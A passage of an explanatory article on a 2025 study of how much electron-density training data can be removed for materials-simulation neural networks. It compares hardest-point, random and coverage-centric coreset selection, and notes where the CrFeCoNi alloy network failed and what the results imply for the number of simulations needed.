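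Coverage-based selection is instead meant to represent the whole range of examples. The electron-density experiment that removed up to 99% of its data used this approach. *Surprisingly High Redundancy in Electronic Structure Data Across Materials* (Hossain, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2025), which reported the experiment, compared three ways of choosing which points to keep. The first kept the points with the highest difficulty scores, which measure how strongly each point would change the network during training. The second chose points at random. The third, coverage-centric coreset selection (CCS), sampled across the whole range of difficulty.

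Keeping only the hardest points failed once the researchers had removed 40–60% of the data. Random selection preserved the original accuracy with up to 40–80% of the data removed, depending on the material, and CCS did so with up to 80–90% removed. With CCS, the networks for aluminium, water and the alloy SiGeSn still predicted energies to within the accepted threshold of 0.0016 hartree per atom when 99% of the data was removed.

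With 99% of its training data removed, the network for the alloy CrFeCoNi exceeded the error threshold on all three kinds of test. Chip.pl mentioned only the failure on versions of the alloy with two missing atoms, but errors also exceeded the threshold for proportions of the four metals that were absent from the training data, and slightly exceeded it for ordinary test cases. The missing-atom test is weaker evidence against removing data than the test on new proportions, because even the network trained on all the data was slightly over the threshold for missing atoms. For the new proportions, networks trained on all or a tenth of the data stayed below it.

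Hossain and colleagues note that this alloy is harder to predict than the other materials, partly because its composition varies so much. The choice of points also mattered more for this alloy. Random selection kept its energies within the threshold only when up to 40% of the points were removed, compared with 90% for CCS.

Removing data points reduced training time by a factor of roughly three to six, but these results do not show that a laboratory could have run 99% fewer simulations. Each simulation gives the electron density at many points, and the researchers removed individual points, so the remaining 1% could still come from nearly all of the simulated arrangements of atoms. They also needed the correct density at every point to calculate the difficulty scores. To reduce the number of simulations as well, Hossain and colleagues suggest stopping when new arrangements of atoms no longer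 appear, or using quick calculations to choose which arrangements need a slower one.
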